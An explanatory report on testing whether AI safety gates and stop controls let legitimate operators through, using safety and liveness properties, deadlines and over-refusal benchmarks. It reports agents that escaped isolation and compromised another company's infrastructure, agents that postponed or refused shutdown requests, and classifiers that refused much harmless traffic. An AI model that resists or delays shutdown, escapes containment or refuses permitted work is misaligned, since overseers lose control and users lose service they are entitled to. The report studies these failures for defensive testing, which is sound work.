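# Testing whether AI safety gates let the right people through

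## What a safety gate is, and the two ways it can fail

A safety gate is a control that decides whether a request, action or command goes ahead. The fingerprint lock on a phone is an everyday example. The phone stores a mathematical template of the owner's finger, compares each new print with it, and unlocks if the similarity score passes a threshold, according to *A Tale of Two Errors*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency. AI companies put gates around their models too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built for its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Programs called classifiers sorted incoming requests and sent any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

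A safety gate can fail by letting the wrong people in or by keeping the right people out. People who test gates mostly check for the first failure, and a test designed around attackers will not detect the second.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, an influential 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations. A legitimate principal is a person or body entitled to have the gate accept a given request or command. This entitlement is specific to the request, so the owner of a phone may unlock that phone but not a neighbour's. Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. A defender in that group who asks for help finding a software flaw is a legitimate principal for that request, whereas the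 same request from a member of the public using Fable 5 goes through the classifiers.

Some requests are commands to stop. An override channel is the full path by which a person stops, pauses or corrects an AI system, from the decision to the confirmed effect. An everyday example is the red button beside an escalator, together with everything that has to happen for a press to halt the steps. The path includes the person's decision, and Perez recounts an accident in which it failed at that point. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The channel failed even though pressing the button required no permission or expertise.

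The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Such a procedure will usually include a gate, because otherwise anyone could use the stop command to attack the system. For instance, *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) models oversight staff as people who must log in with their own credentials before they can intervene. If the login wrongly refuses them, they cannot override the system.

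### The two errors

Anyone who arrives at a gate is either entitled to pass or not, and the gate either admits or refuses them, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The gate admits | The gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Entitled to pass** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Not entitled to pass** | False acceptance | Correct refusal |

A safety gate can fail by false acceptance, admitting someone or something it should refuse, or by false rejection, refusing someone or something it should admit. The term "false rejection" comes from authentication, which checks that people are who they say they are. NIST's security glossary defines the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful identity claims that a system incorrectly denies. This report defines false rejection more broadly, to include refusing any request or command that the sender is entitled to have accepted.

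The researcher who wrote the NIST post was once falsely rejected. After a transatlantic flight home, he tried several airport kiosks, and none could match his face to his passport. He finally got through at a corner kiosk that was better shielded from the light reflecting off his shaved head. Lowering the match threshold would have helped him, but it would also have made it easier for a stranger to pass as him. When a gate compares a score with a threshold, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

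Many engineers would call these errors false positives and false negatives, but the meaning of both terms depends on what the tester counts as a positive. In attack detection, a positive is an attack. NIST's *False Negative* entry uses the term for a security tool missing a threat, or for malicious activity classed as benign. An honest user whom the tool blocks is a false positive. In authentication, a positive is a match with the enrolled user, so an owner who cannot open their own phone is a false negative, and a stranger who can open it is a false positive.

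Research on AI guardrails, meaning gates that screen what a model is asked or tries to do, has inherited this confusion over terms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that control robots, follows the detector convention and uses "false positive rate" for the share of safe instructions that a guardrail wrongly intercepts. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, uses "false block rate" and classifies it as a usability cost, separate from the measures of safety. That classification matters more than the name. It is reasonable when a guardrail stops a robot from fetching a cup, but blocking an operator's command to halt the robot is a safety failure.

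### A gate wired shut

Suppose a safety gate refuses every request. If a tester sends it 100 attacks and 100 legitimate requests, it will stop all the attacks but also turn away all the legitimate requests. A tester who sent only the attacks would prefer this gate to one that stopped 97 of them and admitted 98 of the legitimate requests.

Combining the two sets into a single accuracy figure can hide a gate's failure to let legitimate requests through, because the figure depends on the mix of requests. A gate that blocks everything gets 50% of its decisions right on 100 attacks and 100 legitimate requests, but 99% right on 990 attacks and 10 legitimate requests. The share of attacks blocked and the share of legitimate requests allowed therefore have to be reported separately.

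An experiment has produced something close to the wired-shut gate. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the operation fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is lawful while a delegation is active and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Each of the fifty scenarios has two lawful and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that always blocks gets half the versions wrong. The reviewer is a language model that reads the policy, the request and the evidence. The operation runs only if the reviewer returns a readable decision to allow it.

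One experiment compared two review formats on the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, using 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. The first format asked the model to set out the policy requirements, its findings and its evidence along with the decision. The second used the same prompt but forced the output into a fixed template. Neither format let any forbidden operations through, but the first completed 10 of the 80 lawful operations and the second completed 71.

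With the first format, the surrounding software could not parse much of the model's output, and it blocked whatever it could not parse. This accounted for 58 of the 80 forbidden requests it stopped. The model had judged and denied only the other 22, but a count of prevented attacks would record all 80 as successes. These were fictional requests in a local test environment, so we can infer little about how often deployed guardrails fail this way. The results do show that a gate can be mostly broken and still block every attack.

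The opposite fault appeared in the same study. Jing and colleagues used a filter trained to spot harmful content as a control. It completed every lawful request, so it would have passed a test that used only those, but it also completed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests.

### The missing column in a published test

Jing and colleagues remark that few evaluations test whether a guardrail's decisions follow authorisation in both directions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) shows how this omission happens even when researchers plainly know about false rejection. The paper proposes a layer of software between an AI agent and the robot it controls. Every action the agent proposes must pass through this layer, which checks permissions and policy, monitors the action as it runs, and includes a Human Override Interface with five modes. Depending on the mode, a person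 must approve actions beforehand, must approve only the risky actions that the system escalates, can interrupt at any time, can take direct control, or can review actions afterwards.

To evaluate the interface, Qin and colleagues simulated a workspace that a robot shares with people. The agent requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with human approval and some without. The simulation drew the approvals at random, and no human took part. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the experiment tests the gate mechanism, not the quality of anyone's judgement.

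The results table reports how often unapproved requests were blocked and how often they were incorrectly allowed. With the interface in place, the rates are 100% and 0%. Without it, they are 0% and 100%. Each unapproved request is either blocked or allowed, so the second rate is always 100% minus the first. The table has no column for approved requests, so a gate that ignored the approval signal and refused everything would get the same results as the interface.

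The omission looks more like a reporting oversight than a problem with the method, since the set-up already included approved requests and the researchers only had to count how many got through. The paper's other measurement of the interface also covers only refusals. When the researchers removed the interface from the full system, interception of unauthorised actions fell from 97.2% to 79.3%. Yet in a table matching parts of the system to legal duties, the paper cites the blocking result beside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers people's ability to intervene, interrupt or halt. The override experiment tested whether the robot waits for permission, not whether a person can stop it once it is moving. The researchers left trials with live participants to future work.

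The same paper does measure false rejection elsewhere. For the admission and policy checks that every action must pass, it reports all four outcomes over 1,000 trials:

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | 493 | 17 |
| **Blocked** | 0 | 490 |

The gate refused none of the 493 authorised actions. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, which draws a clean boundary between what policy permits and what it forbids, and they expect false rejections in real deployments, where the boundary is noisier. The five rival methods they tested also refused no authorised actions, including one that had no gate at all, so this part of the test was too easy to tell good gates from bad, although a gate that refused everything would have failed it. They did not run a similar test on the override interface, the part of the system meant to let a person's instructions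 take effect.

### The argument for testing permission

The case for testing both sides of a gate rests on three premises.

1. A test made up only of requests that ought to be refused cannot tell a working gate from a shut one.
2. Blocking a legitimate principal can do as much harm as admitting an attacker.
3. A fault that makes a gate refuse legitimate principals can stay hidden until someone needs the gate.

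Therefore testers must also check that the gate lets legitimate principals through.

The wired-shut example settles the point about refusal tests, but the claims about harm and hidden faults are open to dispute. The classic case against them is in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the opening part of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. They advise designers to deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it, because a mistake in such a scheme tends to refuse permission, which they call "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". They argue that a mistake in a scheme that lists only what to exclude tends to let someone in, and may go unnoticed in normal use. If they are right, false rejection is the preferable error, and users will report it without any special testing.

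Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, replies that the advice depends on the unstated assumption that people use computers to get at information. A user who is refused a file is no worse off than before asking, but a user who is refused control of a machine is left with whatever the machine is doing. His main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried to override the anti-stall software, but nine seconds later it pushed the nose down again, still acting on faulty sensor data. The comparison is loose, since no login check turned the pilots away, but it still shows that "deny" is not always the safe state.

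The word "can" belongs in the harm premise because the harm from a false rejection varies. A phone that rejects its owner's finger makes the owner spend a few seconds typing a password. When an override channel rejects the right person, the harm depends on what the AI system goes on to do, which may be nothing much or may be the very thing the channel was built to prevent. Wrongful stops can also cause harm. As Perez points out, halting an escalator without cause can injure the people riding it. The argument doesn't make false acceptance any less serious than testers already take it to be.

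Saltzer and Schroeder were right to expect quick detection of false rejections when a gate is in constant use. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The Americans were falsely rejected on a very large scale, and no one needed a test to discover it.

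An emergency stop may go years without a legitimate request. If the credential needed to use it expires in that time, nobody will notice, because nobody has tried to use it. Safety engineers call this kind of defect a latent fault. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that unwanted ways into a system go unnoticed because normal use does not include attempts to exercise them. A broken stop command can go unnoticed for the same reason. Someone has to test the stop on purpose and specify beforehand how long the system may take to halt, because without a time limit the tester can't tell whether the stop has failed or is just slow.

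## Safety and liveness properties

The need for a time limit follows from the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which computer scientists drew while trying to prove programs correct. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) studied programs in which several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs, and he needed different techniques for two types of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

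Lamport's first example has one process putting messages into a buffer of limited size and another taking them out. The safety requirement is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. His safety proof covers even runs in which only one of the two processes ever acts. He notes that a liveness proof would have to exclude such runs, but that they make no difference to safety. The safety requirement is therefore met even if the second process never runs and no message is ever received.

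Here, "safety" means only that a specified bad event never happens. A fire door that nobody can open has the safety property "no intruder enters", but it is dangerous because it can trap people in a fire.

### The formal definitions

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider formalized Lamport's wording. They model an execution, one complete run of a program, as an infinite sequence of states in which each step of the program produces the next state. If the program finishes, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set.

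Testers never see a whole execution. They see a prefix, the finite stretch from the start to the moment they stop watching, and the definitions depend on what can still happen after it:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that puts the whole execution in P.

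"Never unlock for a stranger" is a safety property of a phone, because once the log shows that the phone unlocked for a stranger, nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. "The owner eventually gets in" is a liveness property. Even a log of a thousand refusals doesn't violate it, because the next attempt might succeed. Alpern and Schneider's examples of liveness include "guaranteed service", the requirement that every request for service eventually succeeds. The requirement that a gate eventually admit its legitimate principals has the same form.

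The definitions also explain why a gate that admits nobody does so well. Its execution contains no state in which it admits an intruder, so it satisfies every requirement of the form "never admit an intruder", no matter how many intruders there are or how clever their methods.

### Every requirement splits in two

Most real requirements mix the two types. In "Nobody gets in before the owner does, and the owner gets in eventually", the first half is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement can be split into one of each, both of which must hold.

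The proof splits any requirement P into a safety half and a liveness half. An execution has passed the point of no return once no continuation could satisfy P. The safety half contains every execution that never passes that point, and the liveness half contains every execution that either satisfies P or passes it. An execution in both halves never passes the point, so it must satisfy P. The liveness half is a liveness property because any prefix can be continued into an execution in that half. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in the liveness half. Otherwise, the prefix has already passed the point of no return, so every continuation is.

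This split puts everything that a finite record could refute into the safety half, so a tester can ask what remains of a requirement once that part is removed. Alpern and Schneider also show that, for any program with more than one possible state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, but that division is less useful to a tester because it doesn't separate out the refutable part.

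### A specification for a stop control

For a stop control, the safety property covers who can cause a halt, and the liveness property covers whether the halt happens. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, makes both exact. In the formulas below, G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and O means "now or at some earlier moment". "Valid" is true at the moment when someone entitled to stop the AI system issues a stop command, and "halted" is true while the system is stopped. The formulas cover a single run, from start to halt, and exclude tasks that end by themselves.

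| Requirement | In words | In temporal logic | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The system never halts without an earlier valid command | G(halted → O valid) | Safety |
| **Response** | A halt eventually follows every valid command | G(valid → F halted) | Liveness |
| **Deadline** | A halt follows every valid command within 30 seconds | G(valid → F≤30s halted) | Safety |

A false acceptance violates the authority requirement if it lets an impostor stop the system. When the gate falsely rejects an authorized person, the response requirement is not met until the rejection ends.

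Similar formulas already appear in research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against temporal-logic policies before the agent runs it. One example policy for a security team requires every open incident ticket to eventually close, which is a liveness property. Another allows the agent to isolate a computer only with the incident response team's approval, which is a safety property.

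A careless definition of "valid" or "halted" can make the formulas trivial to satisfy. If "valid" means that the gate accepted the command, then a gate that accepts nothing meets the response requirement, because there are no valid commands to respond to. Validity has to depend on whether the sender is entitled to give the command, which the tester must establish separately from the gate's decision.

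"Halted" is harder to define for a system with many parts. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and describes an internal test of about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A command that stopped one agent would have satisfied a formula about that agent while the others kept running. Under the EU AI Act, a system should "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez finds that legal instruments rarely specify what counts as a safe state. A usable specification would list the agents, background jobs and physical actions that must stop, and define the state they should be left in.

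### Choosing a deadline

No finite test can refute the requirement that an AI system eventually halts after a valid stop command. If a tester sends the command and the system is still working an hour later, it might halt in the next minute, and the same is true after a day or a year. The requirement is a liveness property, which by definition means that any finite record of the system's behavior could continue in a way that satisfies it.

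The deadline requirement is different because if the system is still running 31 seconds after a valid command, no later event can undo the violation. *Bounded Response*, a published template for such requirements, requires that whenever one condition holds, a second must hold within a stated number of time units. Its example is a machine that must inform its user of a malfunction within 11 time units.

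A promise that something good will happen formally becomes a safety property once it has a time limit. This odd result led Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, to argue that the standard classification does not fit real-time requirements. He traces the problem to the fact that time passes whether or not the program does anything. A gate that stays shut satisfies "never admit an intruder", but a system that does nothing breaks "halt within 30 seconds" when the time runs out. A tester should therefore time the stop with a clock that the system under test cannot freeze.

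An alternative to setting a deadline is to prove the liveness property. Lamport took this approach, and Nikolaou and colleagues have automated a version of it. Their software translates an agent's plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every state the plan can reach and every step between them. A program called a model checker then looks for a path that breaks a policy, such as the requirement that every path eventually reach the end of the plan. If it finds one, it returns that path so the agent can repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the method may block some safe plans.

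A proof of this kind covers only the plan as modelled. An override channel also depends on a person, a login, a network and perhaps a power supply, and a proof about the software doesn't rule out failures in these, such as an expired password. The channel therefore needs testing as well as proof, and the test needs a deadline by which the operator must get through.

Computer security researchers met the same problem when they tried to define denial of service, in which people cannot use something they are entitled to use. In *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*, Yu and Gligor (1988) say that one group of authorised users denies service to another if it makes the service unavailable for longer than the intended and advertised wait. A course at UC Davis (2026) still teaches denial of service as a delay beyond "a defined maximum waiting time".

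Yu and Gligor also consider a permitted wait that grows without limit. Denial of service is then impossible, because nobody has promised any user the service. Similarly, if a stop control has no deadline, operators can wait forever without anyone having broken a commitment to them. Yu and Gligor observe that ordinary operating systems of their day rarely specified a waiting time and implied only that users would be served eventually, while real-time systems typically specified one. Their proofs assume eventual service, but they say that a system can always detect a denial once someone has specified a maximum wait. The system starts a timer when the user makes the request and sets it to the maximum wait plus the longest time the service should take.

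A laboratory could use the same kind of sum to set the deadline for a stop, allowing, for example, 10 seconds for the gate to accept the command and 20 seconds for the system to halt. Timing the two stages separately would also show which had failed. The logic can't determine whether 30 seconds is short enough, because a formula with a 30-day deadline would be equally well formed. That depends on how much damage the system could do before it halts.

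### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy, as firewalls and most operating-system protections do. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. Adding one to enforce a specification therefore doesn't avoid the problem of testing liveness properties.

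The monitor must evaluate each execution on its own, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a forbidden prefix on the grounds that later steps might make the execution acceptable. If it rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that can be enforced under these three constraints is a safety property.

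Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Schneider adds that blocking more executions never violates a policy that a monitor can enforce, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits no executions. He therefore warns that overly strict policies can have serious adverse consequences while still enforcing everything the original policy required.

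Much of the software that guards AI agents works this way. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that block text as a model generates it and rules that block, log or redirect an action. It rates runtime monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but finds that their guarantees cover only the next step or a short stretch ahead. Nikolaou and colleagues built their plan checker partly because the system it extends, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, judges each tool call separately and returns "allow" or "deny". They point out that such policies cannot naturally express liveness.

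A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is Gligor's maximum waiting time, which requires that no user wait more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property, but a monitor that only cuts off executions can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program is terminated. If the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can enforce it, since a terminated program takes no more steps. A tester can therefore detect when a system exceeds a limit in seconds, even though this kind of monitor can't prevent it.

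Stop controls are a more complicated case because the operator wants the AI system to be cut off. The experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) delivers a halt instruction after an agent's first or second command and counts the agent as stopped only if it issues no further commands, which is a step limit of zero. A monitor could enforce this limit by blocking every command after a valid stop, whether or not the agent would have complied. But the monitor would first have to receive the stop command and recognise it as valid, which is the gate's job.

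A stop test that counts only steps will pass an agent whose last command before the stop started a file transfer that runs for another hour, because the agent issues no further commands. It will also pass an agent that has crashed for unrelated reasons. A stop test needs to limit both new commands and the number of seconds that the effects of earlier commands can continue.

### A stop command lost in the network

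Suppose an operator issues a valid stop command just as the network between the operator and the AI system fails. If the specification counts time from when the gate receives the command, the system has not violated it, because the command never arrived. If it counts from when the operator issues the command, as in the table above, the system is in violation after 30 seconds.

During any network failure longer than 30 seconds, no AI system that depends on that network can guarantee both the deadline requirement and the authority requirement. In one possible run, the operator sends a stop command and the network loses it. In another, the network fails in the same way but nobody has sent a command. The AI system receives the same information in both runs, so it must behave the same way. If it keeps running, it breaks the deadline requirement in the first run. If it halts, it breaks the authority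 requirement in the second, because it has halted without a valid command.

The "eventually" version hides the conflict because a system meets the requirement if it halts once the network recovers and the command gets through, however late that is. Some systems are designed to wait like this. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) explains that when a network splits, a database that must appear to users as a single copy may have to delay operations until the network reconnects. A stop control that had to update such a database before taking effect could wait just as long.

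The specification must therefore either guarantee the deadline only while the network works or permit the system to halt after losing contact. Expiring credentials are a version of the second option. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme in which other parties refuse to deal with an AI agent if its credential has expired or they know it has been revoked. Expiry needs no message, whereas a revocation takes effect only once it reaches those parties. If credentials last ten minutes and the operator has to renew them, an agent that never receives a stop command can keep dealing with those parties for at most ten minutes after the last renewal.

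Credential expiry has two drawbacks. An agent may keep running after its credential expires, losing only the interactions that require it. A network failure that blocks renewals will also cut off an agent that nobody wanted to stop. Whether that is better than letting the agent keep working depends on the task, and is part of the wider choice between fail-open and fail-closed designs.

### A gate that always answers "pending"

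A gate that replies "pending" to every stop command never admits an intruder, so it passes every attack test. It also never refuses anyone, so a tester who counts refusals will record no false rejections. The tester can't catch this gate with the response requirement alone, because a decision could always come later. The tester needs a deadline, after which any undecided command is recorded as a failure.

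AI agents do sometimes postpone shutdown when asked to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions and scored how seven models responded. An agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the digital signature on the request. They counted postponement as non-compliance, which in effect set the deadline at the agent's next reply, with an allowance for the signature check. If the standard had only required agents to stop eventually, no agent that postponed would yet have violated it.

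This choice affected the results most in replays of real developers' sessions. Only 1.4% of responses there were non-compliant, but 70.5% of those were explicit postponements or refusals. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses whose stated reasons the researchers classified, the agent agreed to stop, asked for no delay and mentioned no unfinished work, but still selected the option to postpone. In another case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and then deferred because its finished work was "unsubmitted". On two standard sets of programming tasks, most non-compliant agents instead issued another task command. A test that counted only explicit refusals or postponements would have missed most of those failures.

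Biyani and colleagues classed empty or garbled replies as "no decision" when they contained neither a stop nor further work. That is sensible in a study of whether models resist shutdown, since a garbled reply is poor evidence of resistance. A test of the whole override channel would need a stricter rule, because an empty reply doesn't confirm to the operator that anything has stopped. If no confirmation arrives by the deadline, the stop counts as failed.

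A gate that works correctly can also leave a request pending when demand is too high. Yu and Gligor argue that a shared service cannot prevent every denial of service by itself, because some users can monopolise it. They therefore propose binding all users to conditions of use, which they call user agreements. If AI agents send thousands of routine approval requests to the same queue that carries stop commands, an operator's command may wait behind them even though every component works as designed. A separate queue for stop commands would keep those requests from delaying them, but a test on an idle system would not reveal the need for one.

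### What the logic leaves to measurement

Refusal tests cannot distinguish a working gate from one that is always shut, because both refuse every request in the test. Their records are identical, however many attacks the tester adds.

Adding legitimate commands and a deadline makes the failure detectable, but one failed stop shows only that not every valid command works, and fifty successful stops do not show that every one will. A laboratory will usually want to make a weaker claim, such as "99% of valid commands take effect within 30 seconds". Such claims about many runs fall outside the safety and liveness classification. Wayne's *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* uses response times as an example: a maximum of 10 milliseconds is a safety property, which one slow response can violate, whereas an average of 10 milliseconds is neither safety nor liveness. An average can also look acceptable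 when most stops take a second and one takes an hour. Measuring how often a gate turns away people it should admit requires testing a sample of legitimate requests and counting the failures.

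## False rejection: how it is measured and what AI tests have found

The number of legitimate requests a gate refuses depends on both how good the gate is and how strictly its owner sets it. That number therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many illegitimate requests the gate lets through at the same setting.

### Moving the cut-off

A door might score visitors from 0 to 100 on how closely they resemble enrolled staff, and open if the score reaches a cut-off. In this example, ten members of staff score 91, 88, 84, 79, 77, 73, 70, 66, 58 and 45. Ten strangers score 62, 55, 49, 41, 38, 33, 27, 20, 14 and 8.

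| Cut-off | Strangers admitted | Staff refused |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| **50** | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **65** | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| **95** | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that no stranger got in at a cut-off of 65, but that was also true at 95, where the door opened for nobody. A claim that the door never refuses staff would be equally uninformative, because it would also be true of a door left open.

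This door makes at least two mistakes at every setting because the scores overlap. One stranger scored 62, and two members of staff scored lower. To get below two mistakes, the owner needs better evidence, such as images from a sharper camera or a second credential.

NIST's results for one iris-recognition system, updated in May 2026, show that a stricter setting can cause many more false rejections when the system has less evidence. The system searches a database of 500,000 people. Using both eyes, it missed 0.51% of enrolled people at a setting where it wrongly matched 1% of people who were not enrolled, and 0.61% at a setting ten times stricter. With one eye, the same change in strictness raised the misses from 1.2% to 11.3%.

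Filters that screen requests to AI models usually score danger instead of resemblance and refuse anything above the cut-off. As with resemblance scores, lowering the cut-off can stop more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests has no numerical cut-off to adjust, but its training produces a similar trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that strengthening a model's safety training so that it refuses more toxic prompts can also make it refuse far more harmless prompts that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

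### What biometric testers report

Biometric systems automatically recognize people by their fingerprints, faces, irises and other characteristics. Their testers routinely report both false acceptances and false rejections. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines the "detection error trade-off" as the relationship between the two error rates as the cut-off varies. Testers can publish the whole curve, or one error rate at a stated level of the other.

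Even the trade press gives the false non-match rate together with the false match rate at which it was measured. Biometric Update reports that a face-recognition algorithm from Iris ID had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001. In other words, at a setting strict enough to confuse two different people only once in a million comparisons, the algorithm failed to match about 1% of pairs of images of the same person.

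NIST's current login rules, in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), require a biometric system to wrongly match no more than one impostor in 10,000 in every demographic group. They only recommend that it wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. NIST reasons that a rejected user can often try again or log in another way. NIST also requires organisations to offer every user a non-biometric alternative.

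That reasoning suits someone checking a tax account better than an operator trying to stop an AI system. Failures tend to have causes that persist. The NIST researcher whom several airport kiosks rejected, for example, had a shaved head at each one. If one attempt in 20 failed at random, two in a row would fail only once in 400, but persistent causes are likely to make repeated failures more common than that.

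The rules also require delays to hinder impostors. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt, so an operator with a 30-second deadline would have no time to try again.

Genuine users can also fail before the system compares anything. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to use a fingerprint gate. Twenty have prints too worn to enrol. Of the other 980, ten get no usable reading from the sensor on the day. The gate compares the remaining 970 with their stored prints and wrongly rejects 20. ISO/IEC has a separate measure for each way of counting these people:

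| Measure | Stages it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **False non-match rate** | Comparison | 20 of 970 (2.1%) |
| **False reject rate** | Capture and comparison | 30 of 980 (3.1%) |
| **Generalized false reject rate** | Enrolment, capture and comparison | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |

All three figures are correct, but a supplier who quotes only the smallest has left out most of the people the gate turned away.

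The standard also distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs stored samples through an algorithm. In a scenario evaluation, a group of test subjects uses a complete system in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation measures a system in the setting where it is used, with the people it is meant to serve. Most tests of whether AI models refuse too much are technology evaluations, in which researchers run a stored list of questions through the model.

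### Benchmarks of harmless questions

AI researchers call the refusal of harmless requests "over-refusal" and usually measure it with questions that look dangerous but aren't. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 such questions written by hand, and OR-Bench, from 2024, has 80,000 in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) notes that the XSTest study identified models' overreaction to particular words as a main cause of false refusals.

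Researchers still use both OR-Bench and XSTest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) averages a model's refusals over 962 questions from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. Newer benchmarks build on the same idea. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that marks the words likely to trigger each refusal and another that places requests in realistic multi-turn conversations.

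A model can refuse without saying no, which makes these tests harder to score. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also counts both direct and indirect refusals. A tester who searched only for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss indirect refusals and overstate how often legitimate users get what they need.

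A bigger limitation is that XSTest's questions are harmless no matter who asks them. Anyone may ask how to kill a Python process, so the model never has to consider whether the person asking is entitled to an answer. For many of the requests that matter for a safety gate, the right response depends on who is asking. A model may be right to refuse a stranger who wants help testing an attack on a hospital's network but wrong to refuse the hospital's own security team. A model could answer every question in XSTest and still refuse that team.

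Some studies do vary the person. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to chatbots while changing the user's claimed identity, including which American football team they supported. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models sociodemographic personas. Later Llama and Qwen models wrongly refused less often than earlier ones, but Google's Gemma 2 models did so more often than their predecessors, and the 9-billion-parameter version reached a false refusal rate of 13.18% on a task about offensiveness. These studies can reveal unfair treatment, but traits such as being a football fan don't change what a user is entitled to. Jing and colleagues' benchmark does vary permission, by including lawful and unlawful refunds, but its operations are fictional, so it provides little evidence of how a misuse filter treats a specialist.

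### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic has gone beyond question lists by publishing refusal rates from its users' traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen what people ask Claude and what Claude replies. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In a post about the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that the prototype "refused too many harmless queries". The prototype would have looked ready to use if Anthropic had published only the results of the attacks.

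The researchers then rebuilt the filters. A version covering the same range of weapons reduced wrongful refusals to about 1.74% of traffic. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. According to the post, this increase was not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out another 44%, but too small to measure such a low rate precisely.

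To choose the cut-offs for the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues first capped wrongful refusals, allowing, for example, an increase of at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. Among the settings that stayed within every cap, they picked the one that caught the most attacks. NIST's login rules have the opposite priority, with a firm limit on wrongful matches and a softer target for wrongful rejections. Either order can be sensible, but the designer has to decide which error to cap, and the choice for an AI system's stop control may differ from the choice for its chat filter.

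An average refusal rate can hide the people a filter affects most. The same paper reports that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable on chemistry-related questions than on Claude.ai traffic as a whole. Chemists ask such questions for work, so they are probably wrongly refused more often than the average user.

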